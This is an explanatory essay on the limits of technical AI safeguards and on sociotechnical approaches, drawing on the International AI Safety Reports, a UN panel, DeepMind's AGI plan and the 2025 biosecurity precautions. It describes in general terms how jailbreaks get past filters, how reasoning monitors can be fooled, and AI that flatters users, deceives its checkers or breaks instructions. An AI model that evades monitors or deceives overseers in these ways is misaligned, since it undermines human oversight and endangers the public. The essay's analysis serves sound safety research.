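# The limits of technical AI safety measures and the case for sociotechnical approaches

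## The harms of general-purpose AI and the measures against them

AI safety measures are the steps that developers, governments and other organisations take to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Some change the technology, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering the requests it receives. Others change what people and institutions do around the technology, through laws, audits, police work or public health. Researchers and policymakers disagree about how much either kind can achieve, and some doubt that anyone can judge a model's safety without looking at who uses it and where.

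The argument is mostly about general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, unlike a chess program, which performs one. Developers train such a model rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They run huge amounts of text, images or other data through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to improve the network's output. The model is only part of what people use. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. An AI agent is a model with added software that lets it plan, use tools and act on a computer with little supervision.

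The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Police say that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot her mother and stepbrother at home and then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school. The province has sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, alleging that she used the chatbot to plan the attack (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026, citing the Guardian).

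Malfunction is harmful behaviour that no user intended. Bengio and colleagues give a harmless example, adapted from a real AI response. A user posed a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The answer is a coffee bean, but the model, which did not work through intermediate steps before answering, replied "sugar cube" and justified each line, claiming for instance that white sugar looks dark once it is in the coffee. A fluent wrong answer is much worse when the question is whether a 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of falls should take a blood thinner, and even an experienced doctor needs time to check the reply. The extreme case of malfunction is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Much research on malfunction concerns alignment, a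 model's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

Systemic risk comes from the wide deployment of AI across society, and it can arise while every single system works as its developer meant it to. In evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. No filter could have caught that. Each request to draft a press release is innocent, and the harm, if there is one, lies in the total. (EU law uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from the most capable models.)

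### One request inside a hosted system

Suppose someone with an ordinary chatbot account asks for laboratory instructions for producing a dangerous virus. The chatbot is hosted, meaning the model runs on computers the developer controls and the user reaches it through a website or an app, so the developer can stop the request at several points.

The earliest measure is to filter the training data, months before any user types a request. A model that has learned from virology papers may be better at helping with harmful biology, so a developer can remove such papers before training starts. Where this works, the model has little dangerous knowledge for anyone to extract. But whether a paper is harmful depends on context, and the people who curate the data cannot know who will later ask the model for what. They also make mistakes, since the data sets are enormous and in many languages. Bengio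 and colleagues report that filtering seems to limit broad domains of knowledge better than narrow behaviours.

Training on this data produces a base model, which has wide knowledge but does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Safety training is meant to make it do so, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model answers sample prompts, and people rate the answers. In the virus case, they would presumably rate a refusal high and a recipe low. An algorithm then uses the ratings as a reward and adjusts the weights so that highly rated kinds of answer become more likely. After many rounds, the model tends to refuse the virus request and similar ones.

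Training a model on human ratings rewards it for winning the raters' approval, which is a decent but flawed stand-in for good behaviour. As a result, models trained this way sometimes flatter their users, for example by praising a haiku that has the wrong number of syllables. The good behaviour they learn can also fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations. Some researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that were scarce in their training data. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they construct jailbreaks themselves and train the model to resist them. This requires specific examples of failure, so it tends to lag behind attackers, who keep finding new jailbreaks.

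An input filter checks the user's text for signs of harm before it reaches the model. It should catch the virus request in its plain form, but people have disguised harmful requests by writing them in Morse code or Swahili. Many current models resist most of the published tricks, though new ones keep appearing. A harmful task is even harder to catch when the user splits it across conversations. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a person asks in one conversation how to get at the ignition switch of an older car, and in another which wires in such a switch must touch for the car to start. Somebody repairing a car could reasonably ask either question, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot connect them.

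The next safeguard is the model itself, which may refuse a harmful request because of its training. It processes the whole conversation so far, so it has more context than a filter on a single message, but it cannot check who the user is. A student, a health official or an attacker could use the same words to ask about the weaknesses of national plans against biological threats. Many models also generate a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before the answer, and the developer can scan this for signs of harmful plans. Such scanning is useful but not fully reliable. If developers train a model to produce innocent-looking reasoning, it can learn to produce misleading reasoning.

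An output filter then checks the answer. Disguising the question helps the attacker less here because the filter checks the recipe itself, though some jailbreaks also get the model to reply in code. Filters require extra computing power, and because they examine only text, they cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from a poisoner when both would receive the same paragraph about a standard laboratory technique.

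Account monitoring lets the developer look at one person's behaviour over time. Software or staff can consider the two ignition questions together, and the developer can close the account. Some forms of misuse are still difficult to detect, and enforcement can shut out people with good reasons to ask, including safety researchers. Once the account is closed, the developer can no longer monitor the user, who may go to another chatbot.

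Developers usually combine several of these stages so that one can stop what another misses, which is called defence-in-depth. The combination adds less protection when the stages fail for the same reasons. Developers also test their systems before release, but the results do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, a problem known as the evaluation gap.

All of this assumes that the developer hosts the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights (numerical parameters) anyone can download, run and modify. Someone who runs it on a private computer can leave out the filters and undo the safety training with some further training, and the developer has no account to monitor. Removing data before training is harder to undo. The developer cannot recall the weights after release, so the debate about releasing them often focuses on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing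 models and other technologies already pose.

### The same threat outside the system

Even if every stage fails and the user gets the instructions, making a virus still requires materials. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences and check who their customers are. These checks work equally well whether the customer found the sequence through an AI chat or in a library, but they don't stop anyone from ordering from a company that doesn't screen.

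Police can question a suspect or search a house, which no filter can do, but somebody usually has to tell them where to look. In the Tumbler Ridge case, Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI's safety team flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence in June 2025, some eight months before the attack, and that the company did not alert the police. Lawsuits allege that staff recommended alerting them and that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled the staff (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies the claims. Whichever side is right, the technical part of the job, detection, had worked, and the dispute is over what people at the company did with the result.

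Hospitals and public health agencies respond only after people have fallen ill. Early detection networks can spot an unusual outbreak, contact tracing and quarantine can slow it, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics allow treatment to start quickly. These measures can be used without knowing whether a chatbot was involved, but Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI-related threats.

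Liability law mostly applies later still, when somebody sues, but it can also change the software. British Columbia is seeking damages from OpenAI to pay for the province's recovery, and a court order that would change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province also alleges that reforms promised after public apologies from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were never made, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). A developer that expects to pay for such failures has a reason to build better monitoring or alert the authorities sooner.

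A technical safeguard is a measure built into a model, or into the software around it, to prevent or detect harmful behaviour. Examples range from curated training data to account monitoring. An institutional measure is a rule, commitment, audit or reporting duty that governs how developers and deployers (those who put a system into use) behave. A legal duty to report threats to the police would be an institutional measure, as is a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a developer's published plan for testing its models and adding safeguards as they become more capable. Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025. Societal resilience is a society's ability to resist shocks and harms, absorb those that get through, recover afterwards and adapt before the next one. For example, DNA screening helps society resist a biological attack, quarantine helps absorb it, and stockpiled medicine speeds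 recovery.

The categories of measures overlap. Bengio and colleagues count liability law among the measures for resilience, although its direct effect is on how companies behave. Account monitoring combines software with a non-technical policy on when to call the police.

### What "sociotechnical" means

A sociotechnical approach treats safety as depending on both a technology and the people, organisations, incentives and rules around it. The word comes from British coal mining, and Trist (1981) gives a first-hand account in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a London organisation that studied how groups behave, was looking for ways to raise productivity in British industry. In the newly nationalised coal mines, output had not risen in step with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%.

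Ken Bamforth, a former miner who was training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and saw that work on a new seam, the Haighmoor, was organised differently. In the usual mechanised "longwall" method, large numbers of men each did a single task while supervisors coordinated them, often harshly. On the Haighmoor, small groups swapped roles and shifts and largely ran their own affairs. Absenteeism was low, accidents were infrequent and productivity was high. Trist concluded that work with the same machinery can be organised in more than one way, and that results depend on how well the equipment and the social arrangements fit each other. Trist, Higgin and colleagues later studied pits in Durham on the same principle, treating each production unit as a "socio-technical system".

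The Haighmoor story has an obvious weakness as evidence. Better roof control had made a different mining method possible in that seam, so the organisation of the men was not the only change. But the story does show that someone who inspected only the machinery would have missed much of what was going on.

People have since come to use the word more loosely. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a 2024 brief from the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf complain that official documents often leave it undefined and that some technologists use it to dismiss social problems as someone else's job. Even people who use the word carefully can mean two importantly different things by it.

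The weak claim is that society needs social measures as well as technical ones. Cullen O'Keefe defends something close to it in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), which argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that choosing between them takes skill. A developer could accept this and keep testing models exactly as before, while also supporting DNA screening.

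The strong claim is that nobody can define or assess safety for the technology alone. O'Keefe was replying to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model nobody can misuse is as unlikely as a computer nobody can use for bad things. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (the AUC is a common score for a model's performance), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) studied industrial disasters and reached a similar position, that safety emerges from the interaction of parts, including people, and that accidents can happen when no part has failed. In their view, good test scores are necessary but do not establish safety. In one of their cases, the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. The subsystem in the new aircraft differed in important ways that pilots did not know about,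 and fatal crashes followed.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a self-driving car together with its roads, speed limits and weather, whereas work on the most advanced AI typically examines what a model might do apart from any particular application. Including a system's surroundings in the assessment is difficult in practice. *The Missing Variable* (2025) reviewed risk assessment methods for AI and conventional systems, and found none that included sociotechnical considerations in its mathematical expression for risk.

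The strong claim is hard to defend for the first stage of the virus request. A model that never learned the recipe and cannot work it out will not give it to anyone in any setting, which looks very much like a safety property of the model. The claim is more persuasive for the ignition questions or the paragraph of laboratory technique, where the same words are harmless or dangerous depending on who reads them.

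If technical safeguards have major limits, society has to decide how far to rely on other measures. Someone who holds only the weak claim can compare how often filters fail, how often DNA screening catches what they let through, and what each costs. Someone who holds the strong claim would object that a filter's failure rate can't be usefully compared until we know who is using the system and whether anyone will act on the filter's alarms.

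## What international assessments say about safeguards

Since 2023, governments have asked scientists for several large reviews of the evidence on AI and its risks. These reviews are a sensible place to start when judging how far to trust technical safeguards. The reviewers agree that safeguards help but are not good enough, though the wording has changed from one review to the next. The list of harms has also changed, which affects which remedies readers learn about.

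### Who wrote the reviews

The series began with the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared account of the science. The UK government published an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in May 2024. Independent experts wrote it under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who has chaired every edition since. The full version, the *International AI Safety Report*, came out in January 2025, just before a summit in France, and covered evidence up to early December 2024. Both versions broadly conclude that developers have a range of technical methods for reducing risk, all of which have limitations.

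Two shorter updates followed. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered only the past year's changes in safeguards and risk management. The second full edition (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026 and draws on evidence from before December 2025. Its writers had the final say, but nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback, as did companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose own safeguards were among the report's subjects.

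In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity (United Nations, 2026). The panel's mandate excludes military AI. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. The report has no stated cut-off date, but its latest sources date from May 2026. The members broadly agree with the text, though they do not have to endorse every point, and they plan to publish a first full report in 2027.

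None of these groups may recommend policy. The 2026 report presents "challenges for policymakers" instead of proposals, and the mandate of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". This rule is hard to follow, and both groups make statements that would ordinarily count as recommendations. The 2026 report states that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, and the UN panel writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. Still, the rule lets both groups call a safeguard weak without having to say whether a government should demand a better one or accept the risk.

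Agreement between the reviews is weaker evidence than it appears, because they share contributors. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two more of its members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the 2026 report, which the panel cites for several of its main safety points. But the 2026 report's contributors also include people who don't expect engineering to solve everything, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that safety is not a property of the model, and John McDermid, who contrasted AI testing with the older practice of assessing a machine together with its surroundings.

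### Ten obstacles

Bengio and colleagues begin the 2026 report's chapter on risk management by listing ten challenges, which they sort into four groups.

Three of the challenges are gaps in scientific understanding. The goal that developers set in training captures only part of what they want from a model. Nobody can reliably explain why a model gave a particular answer. A model's behaviour in tests can also differ from its behaviour in real use, a problem known as the evaluation gap. In some older industries, a product must meet a numerical reliability standard before it can be sold, but computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

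Another issue is information asymmetry. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping the model secure, but they can also use secrecy to hide the use of unlicensed data. Outsiders can't simply repeat the work to check it, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

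Market failures arise because a company collects the revenue from a product while other people bear much of the harm. If someone uses an AI system to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, the classmate is harmed, and the developer may never hear of it. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Lawsuits could in principle correct this, but it is often unclear whom to sue because the developer, application builder, deployer and user may all have contributed.

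The last group concerns institutions and coordination. Major laws take years to pass, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month. Many services in medicine, finance and education use the same few models, so one fault can affect all of them. A system from one country can also cause harm in another.

Most of the diagnosis by Bengio and colleagues is about companies, markets and governments. Only the three scientific gaps are about how the technology works. Even if researchers closed those gaps and could read a model's inner workings, a company under pressure from a rival would still have a reason not to check them, and a regulator would still need permission to look. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that policymakers would lack information even if the science were complete.

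Their remedies are also mixed. The longest of the next four sections, at about fifteen pages, covers what organisations do, including tests, incident reports, whistleblower protection and developers' own safety frameworks. Technical safeguards get twelve pages, open-weight models six and societal resilience eight.

### What each safeguard is good for, and what is wrong with it

The technical section has a table of 17 safeguards, and almost every entry gives a method's use and then its weakness. It includes data filtering, training on human feedback, adversarial training, content filters, and the monitoring of accounts and reasoning, with the same problems seen earlier in the virus request example. The table below summarizes Bengio and colleagues' entries for eight of the others.

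| Safeguard | Use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | Further training suppresses a dangerous ability, such as knowledge of biological threats | The suppression may not hold, and it can affect other abilities |
| Pluralistic alignment | Training makes a model take account of several conflicting viewpoints | People still disagree, and there is no widely accepted way to balance their views |
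| Interpretability and verification tools | Researchers study a model's internal workings, or try to prove that it has some safety property | The methods rest on assumptions and are rarely competitive in practice |
| Monitoring of hardware | Checks on the chips show what is running and who is running it | Some threats are invisible at this level, and some methods need special chips |
| Monitoring of internal computation | Software looks for signs of deception inside the model | Current methods are not robust or reliable |
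| Human in the loop | A person can overrule the system | People trust the system too much and decide too slowly |
| Sandboxing | Barriers stop an agent from acting directly on the outside world | The agent can't do jobs that require such action |
| Watermarks and metadata | Hidden marks or file data identify AI-generated content | People can forge or remove them |

More research might well fix some of these weaknesses, for example by producing unlearning that holds or a monitor that reliably catches deception. But a better sandbox would not remove the tradeoff in sandboxing, because blocking an agent from posting to the internet prevents useful posts as well as harmful ones. Pluralistic alignment has to deal with people's disagreements over questions such as euthanasia, which nobody expects a training method to settle.

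Human oversight is unusual in a table of technical safeguards because its weakness lies in the person. Elsewhere in the report, Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. The size of this "automation bias" seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. An employer controls most of these factors. A hospital that gives a doctor ten seconds to approve each AI reading has a different safeguard from one that gives her ten minutes, even if both use the same software. Trist similarly found that the effects of coal-cutting machinery depended on how the work was organised.

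The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that putting a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the result. The panel would place people where uncertainty is high, where context or ethical judgement matters, and where automated checks are not yet possible. It adds that human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement with clear expectations about when someone must step in, whether they can reverse what an AI agent did, and who is accountable for it.

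The original table gives no failure rates, which is a serious gap. Bengio and colleagues call content filters "very effective" against accidents and misuse and add that some attacks get past them. Both claims can be true, but a reader cannot tell whether a filter fails once in ten attempts or once in a million, and most practical decisions would depend on that rate.

### From "all flawed" to "cannot keep pace"

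The last two reports in the Bengio series both depict safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. The November 2025 caption says current techniques "are all flawed", while the February 2026 caption says they "have flaws". Both say that layering them gives "much stronger protection". A single edit doesn't show much, but the rest of the February report has the same measured tone. It calls technical safeguards "useful but imperfect" and concludes that current risk management is "improving but insufficient".

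Bengio and colleagues list the verdict of "insufficient" among the core findings on which their contributors largely agree. Just before it, they write that the contributors disagree about how far current safeguards will prove adequate. The two statements are consistent only because "insufficient" is a fairly loose word. The 2026 report sets no acceptable level of risk, and Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody has an established way of checking a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before release. The verdict shows that a large group of specialists is dissatisfied, but not how much better the safeguards would have to get.

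The UN panel's central warning, as given on its web page, is that current safeguards "cannot keep pace" with the growth of AI's capabilities. Safeguards can improve every year and still fall behind. The text of the report is a little more careful than the web page. There, the panel writes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods of keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking.

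The panel may well be right, but it compares how fast capabilities and safeguards are improving, and has a good measurement only for capabilities. One of its charts tracks an index that combines about 40 benchmarks. The best models gained 8.1 points a year on it until April 2024, and have gained 15.3 points a year since. None of these reports has a matching chart for safeguards. The closest is a graph of one type of attack, which uses developers' own figures and shows defences slowly improving.

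Capabilities have certainly moved since February. Several statements in the 2026 report were already out of date by the summer:

- Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In July the panel predicted that agents would soon manage tasks that take days or weeks. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.
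- Their main example of AI in cyber security was an agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a competition. By July the panel could describe models that had found many previously unknown flaws across major operating systems and web browsers, including one that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security.
- They put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. The panel's figure is over a billion.

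Their statement that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control also rests on evidence from 2025. The panel, by contrast, writes that agents already violate instructions in some cases and that science cannot guarantee they will follow them.

The February assessment of safeguards applies to weaker models than the ones people use now. The same gap in a filter is more dangerous when the model behind it can find flaws in an operating system. But safeguards have changed too, so none of this shows that the assessment was too favorable.

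According to the panel, developers withheld those flaw-finding models from the general public and gave access to selected organisations, which could use them to find and repair weaknesses. Restricting who may use a model is not one of the 17 technical safeguards; Bengio and colleagues list access controls and staged release under organisational practices. The panel criticises the fact that developers set the thresholds for such decisions themselves, without standard tests or outside verification.

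The panel also has doubts about rules as an alternative to filters. Its chapter on governance counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, and finds them fragmented, concentrated at the corporate level and mostly untested. Some include no way to measure their effect, and others track only inputs such as money spent or institutions founded. Bengio and colleagues likewise found little evidence on whether resilience measures work. The reviewers' doubts about technical safeguards are better documented than their doubts about the alternatives, partly because more people have tried to break the safeguards.

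### The evidence dilemma

Both groups describe a timing problem they call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its effects arrives. A government that acts early may lock in a rule that doesn't work or even does harm, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to something it could have prevented.

The 2026 report gives an example of how an early rule can go wrong. Some current rules use the amount of computing power spent on training a model to decide how much risk management its developer must do. Training compute was a fair proxy for ability as long as developers improved their models mainly by training bigger ones. Developers then found that they could also get better answers by letting a trained model compute for longer on each question, which a training threshold does not count. Waiting also has risks, most obviously with open-weight models. If researchers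 discover a year after release that a model is dangerous, they will have strong evidence, but copies of the model will already be widespread.

Developers faced this dilemma in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that their new models might help someone make a biological weapon. They released the models with stronger security and monitoring as a precaution, as Bengio and colleagues describe in the November update.

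The February version gives about equal weight to acting too early and acting too late. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leans towards acting. It writes that policymakers need evidence for their decisions, but that by the time they have it, it may be too late. It says less about rules that turn out badly, although it complains that some countries have passed AI laws that contradict each other.

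Evidence can be missing for two reasons, which neither version of the dilemma quite separates. Some of it does not exist yet, such as evidence of what ten years of chatbot use does to a child's reasoning. But some is already in companies' internal test results and records of how people use their products. A duty to disclose might make that evidence available, while waiting won't. Such a duty is also fairly safe to try early, because even if it does little to reduce harm directly, it leaves the government better informed for its next decision. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to take steps of this kind, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, though Bengio and colleagues think it is too soon to say how useful they are. The UN panel lists better tests, research into models' inner workings and monitoring after release, and concludes that the dilemma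 is "serious but not insurmountable", which seems right for the part that depends on access to existing evidence.

### What the 2026 report left out

The January 2025 report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They did so because the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited, and because they expected other bodies, including the UN panel, to address the broader concerns.

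The harms a report covers affect the remedies it considers. Suppose a company uses AI to sort job applications, and the system marks down qualified people because of their race. Nobody attacked the system or made a dangerous request, so a filter for dangerous requests would not help. Better training data might, but rejected applicants also need a way to find out how the system reached its decision, and a court or regulator to complain to. Safety training also won't reduce the water and electricity that data centres consume. Much of the remedy for harms like these is legal or organisational. A report that leaves them out covers mostly misuse and malfunction, for which a technical fix is at least easy to imagine.

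The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers most of the topics that the other assessments set aside, so its remedies differ from theirs. It recommends that organisations assess an AI system's effects on human rights throughout the system's life, and points to a practical method that draws on more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities. It also calls for enough transparency for people to obtain a legal remedy when a system violates their rights. It finds that environmental effects are not even measured in a standard way. It gives copyright the least attention, mentioning it only in passing.

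Despite its narrower scope, the 2026 report goes beyond technical measures. It still covers jobs and human autonomy, and its suggestions for these include teaching people how to use AI well and "reliance drills", in which an employer tests whether staff trust an AI system too much. The narrower scope did bring the report closer to the developers' own safety frameworks, most of which concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and highly autonomous AI. Bengio and colleagues observe that those frameworks give less attention to harms such as unlawful surveillance. A milder version of this criticism could be made of their own report, because it sets privacy aside.

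### Society as the last slice

In their Swiss cheese diagram of November 2025, Bengio and colleagues call societal resilience the "final layer". They say they mention it for completeness and leave it to the next report. One could read this as a sociotechnical view of safety, since it includes society, or as a technical view with society added on.

The drawing favours the second reading. It shows danger starting at the model and passing through training, filters and monitoring before it reaches society. It doesn't show that society also strongly affects those earlier slices. Competition influences how long a company tests its filter, and a hurried reviewer leaves a large hole in a slice that looks technical. The drawing also leaves out harm that needs no hole, such as job losses caused by AI that works properly.

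The International AI Safety Report 2026 says in its section on risk management that defence-in-depth may be less effective against systemic risks, and refers the reader to its section on resilience. That section presents resilience as a form of defence-in-depth and includes labour market disruption among the risks it addresses, so the reference is circular.

The assessment's text covers social context better than its figure does. It says that the effect of a safeguard depends on its "broader sociotechnical and governance context", and that risks come from a model's interactions with people, organisations and other technologies as well as from the model alone. Several of its resilience measures, such as outside audits before release, also act long before any shock. This diagnosis partly supports the strong claim that nobody can assess safety for the technology alone, but most of the remedies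 need only the weaker claim that social measures should accompany technical ones. To connect the diagnosis to the remedies, the assessment would need to explain how the obstacles damage the safeguards. Its table of 17 methods mentions people who trust the machine too much, but not companies that weaken a filter because customers find it annoying.

A group of technical researchers had meanwhile said that their own work would not be enough. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, including academics, officials and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that technical solutions are "necessary" but "not sufficient" for the overall safety of AI. This statement appears in the introduction, which explains why policy research is outside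 the paper's scope and doesn't argue for either claim. The statement is good evidence of what a wide range of specialists was willing to endorse, but it gives little indication of how much technical work could contribute to safety.

Song and colleagues also classify research on societal resilience under "control", alongside the monitoring of AI systems. They use the term to mean watching a system after its creation and intervening where necessary, often in a feedback loop. This makes society the outermost feedback loop. Their engineering approach has the merit of treating social measures as something to design and test, but it leaves less room for the possibility that the people who operate the controls profit from the risks they are supposed to limit.

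They concede that such categories depend on where one draws the system's boundary. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to the system's design if one counts it as part of the system, and to the controls around the system if one does not. The boundary can also be widened to include users, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does. Its chapter on governance says that evaluators must examine the deployed system with its tools, environment and users, "not the model alone".

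That "must" is a strong word for a group that is not allowed to prescribe policy, and acting on it would be difficult. Evaluators who want to study a chatbot together with its users need records of how people use it. Developers hold those records, and the panel finds no common standard for analysing them without invading people's privacy. Developers of open-weight models have no such records to share.

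## The case for layered technical safeguards

People who accept that safety depends partly on users and institutions can still want to rely mainly on technical safeguards. Their main reason is that a company that hosts a model can change its training, filters and account rules without anyone's permission. A government that wants every DNA supplier to screen orders has to pass a law and depend on other countries to do the same.

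A repair to a hosted model also reaches every user at once. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's plan to strengthen its filters against a newly found jailbreak within days to weeks. Staff can have a language model write many similar attacks, then train a filter to block them. Repairs to an open-weight model don't reach every user, since people can keep running old copies.

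Safeguards also act earlier than quarantine, which starts only once people are sick. A filter can stop a recipe from reaching an attacker, and there is usually more than one chance to do so. OpenAI and outside biosecurity experts worked through how someone might make a weapon from a known respiratory virus. They concluded that this person would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety document published with the product.

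### DeepMind's plan for two risks out of four

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, hopes to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean a system that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort the risks by what drives them:

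- **Misuse:** a user instructs the system to cause harm, for example by attacking a power station's computers.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It might give answers that convince the people checking them although it knows the answers are wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
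- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

Misalignment and mistakes are both kinds of malfunction, and structural risks overlap heavily with systemic ones. The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to make severe accidents very unlikely. They leave out structural risks because each may need its own remedy, often new norms or institutions that a developer can't supply.

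The first of these omissions depends on how Shah and colleagues define severe harm: harm big enough to significantly damage humanity. Neither the Boeing 737 MAX crashes nor the Tumbler Ridge shooting would qualify. So even if the plan works perfectly, most of the harm that courts and regulators deal with today could continue. Shah and colleagues call technical work "only half of the picture" and want governance to supply common standards, so that competition doesn't push developers into cutting corners.

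Within those limits, the plan has a sensible structure. To guard against misuse, it combines refusal training with monitoring, restrictions on who can use a dangerous model, and security against theft of the weights. To guard against misalignment, the developer first tries to train a model that does what people want, using AI to help people judge work they could not check alone. Because this training may fail and leave a model that works against the developer, the plan also limits the model's access to what its job needs and uses other software to monitor what it does.

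Shah and colleagues think very powerful AI could plausibly exist by 2030, so they favour measures that developers can add quickly to existing training methods. They also expect monitoring to improve as AI does. This partly answers the UN panel's warning that safeguards "cannot keep pace" with capabilities, because a company with a better model can use it to build a better monitor.

### Precautions against biological weapons in 2025

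The three leading developers had to put such plans into practice between May and August 2025. Each had already described a level of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold was significantly helping people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's was meaningfully helping a novice cause severe biological harm. Google's was substantially raising the chance that someone with few resources would cause a mass casualty event.

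No company established that its new model had reached the threshold, but none could rule it out. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on tests related to weapons, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. In Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), 15 experts who played through possible attacks estimated that the model helped substantially more than web searches at some stages. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that in such cases the company wanted to "bias towards caution" (TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

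Companies took different precautions. Anthropic put new filters on Claude Opus 4, which at first covered only biological weapons, and added slower monitoring to look for attacks the filters missed. Google limited how fast people could send requests and had experts review suspicious conversations. It could then disable the accounts of people who had clearly misused the model.

OpenAI published the most numbers, for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. The model itself gave safe responses to 87.9% of a set of hard prompts from testers with relevant doctorates. A fast filter checks whether a text concerns biology, and it caught 96% of the texts that did. It passes these to a slower model, which rates how dangerous they are and caught 83.8% of the dangerous cases in a deliberately difficult test. These checks run on everything users send, on the agent's use of tools,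 and on its final answer. OpenAI also scans conversations for signs that an account holder is trying to make a weapon, and it may report extreme cases to the police.

In testing, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks, meaning methods that worked across many dangerous questions. It had help that an ordinary attacker would lack, including the monitor's written reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy text. OpenAI says it patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure.

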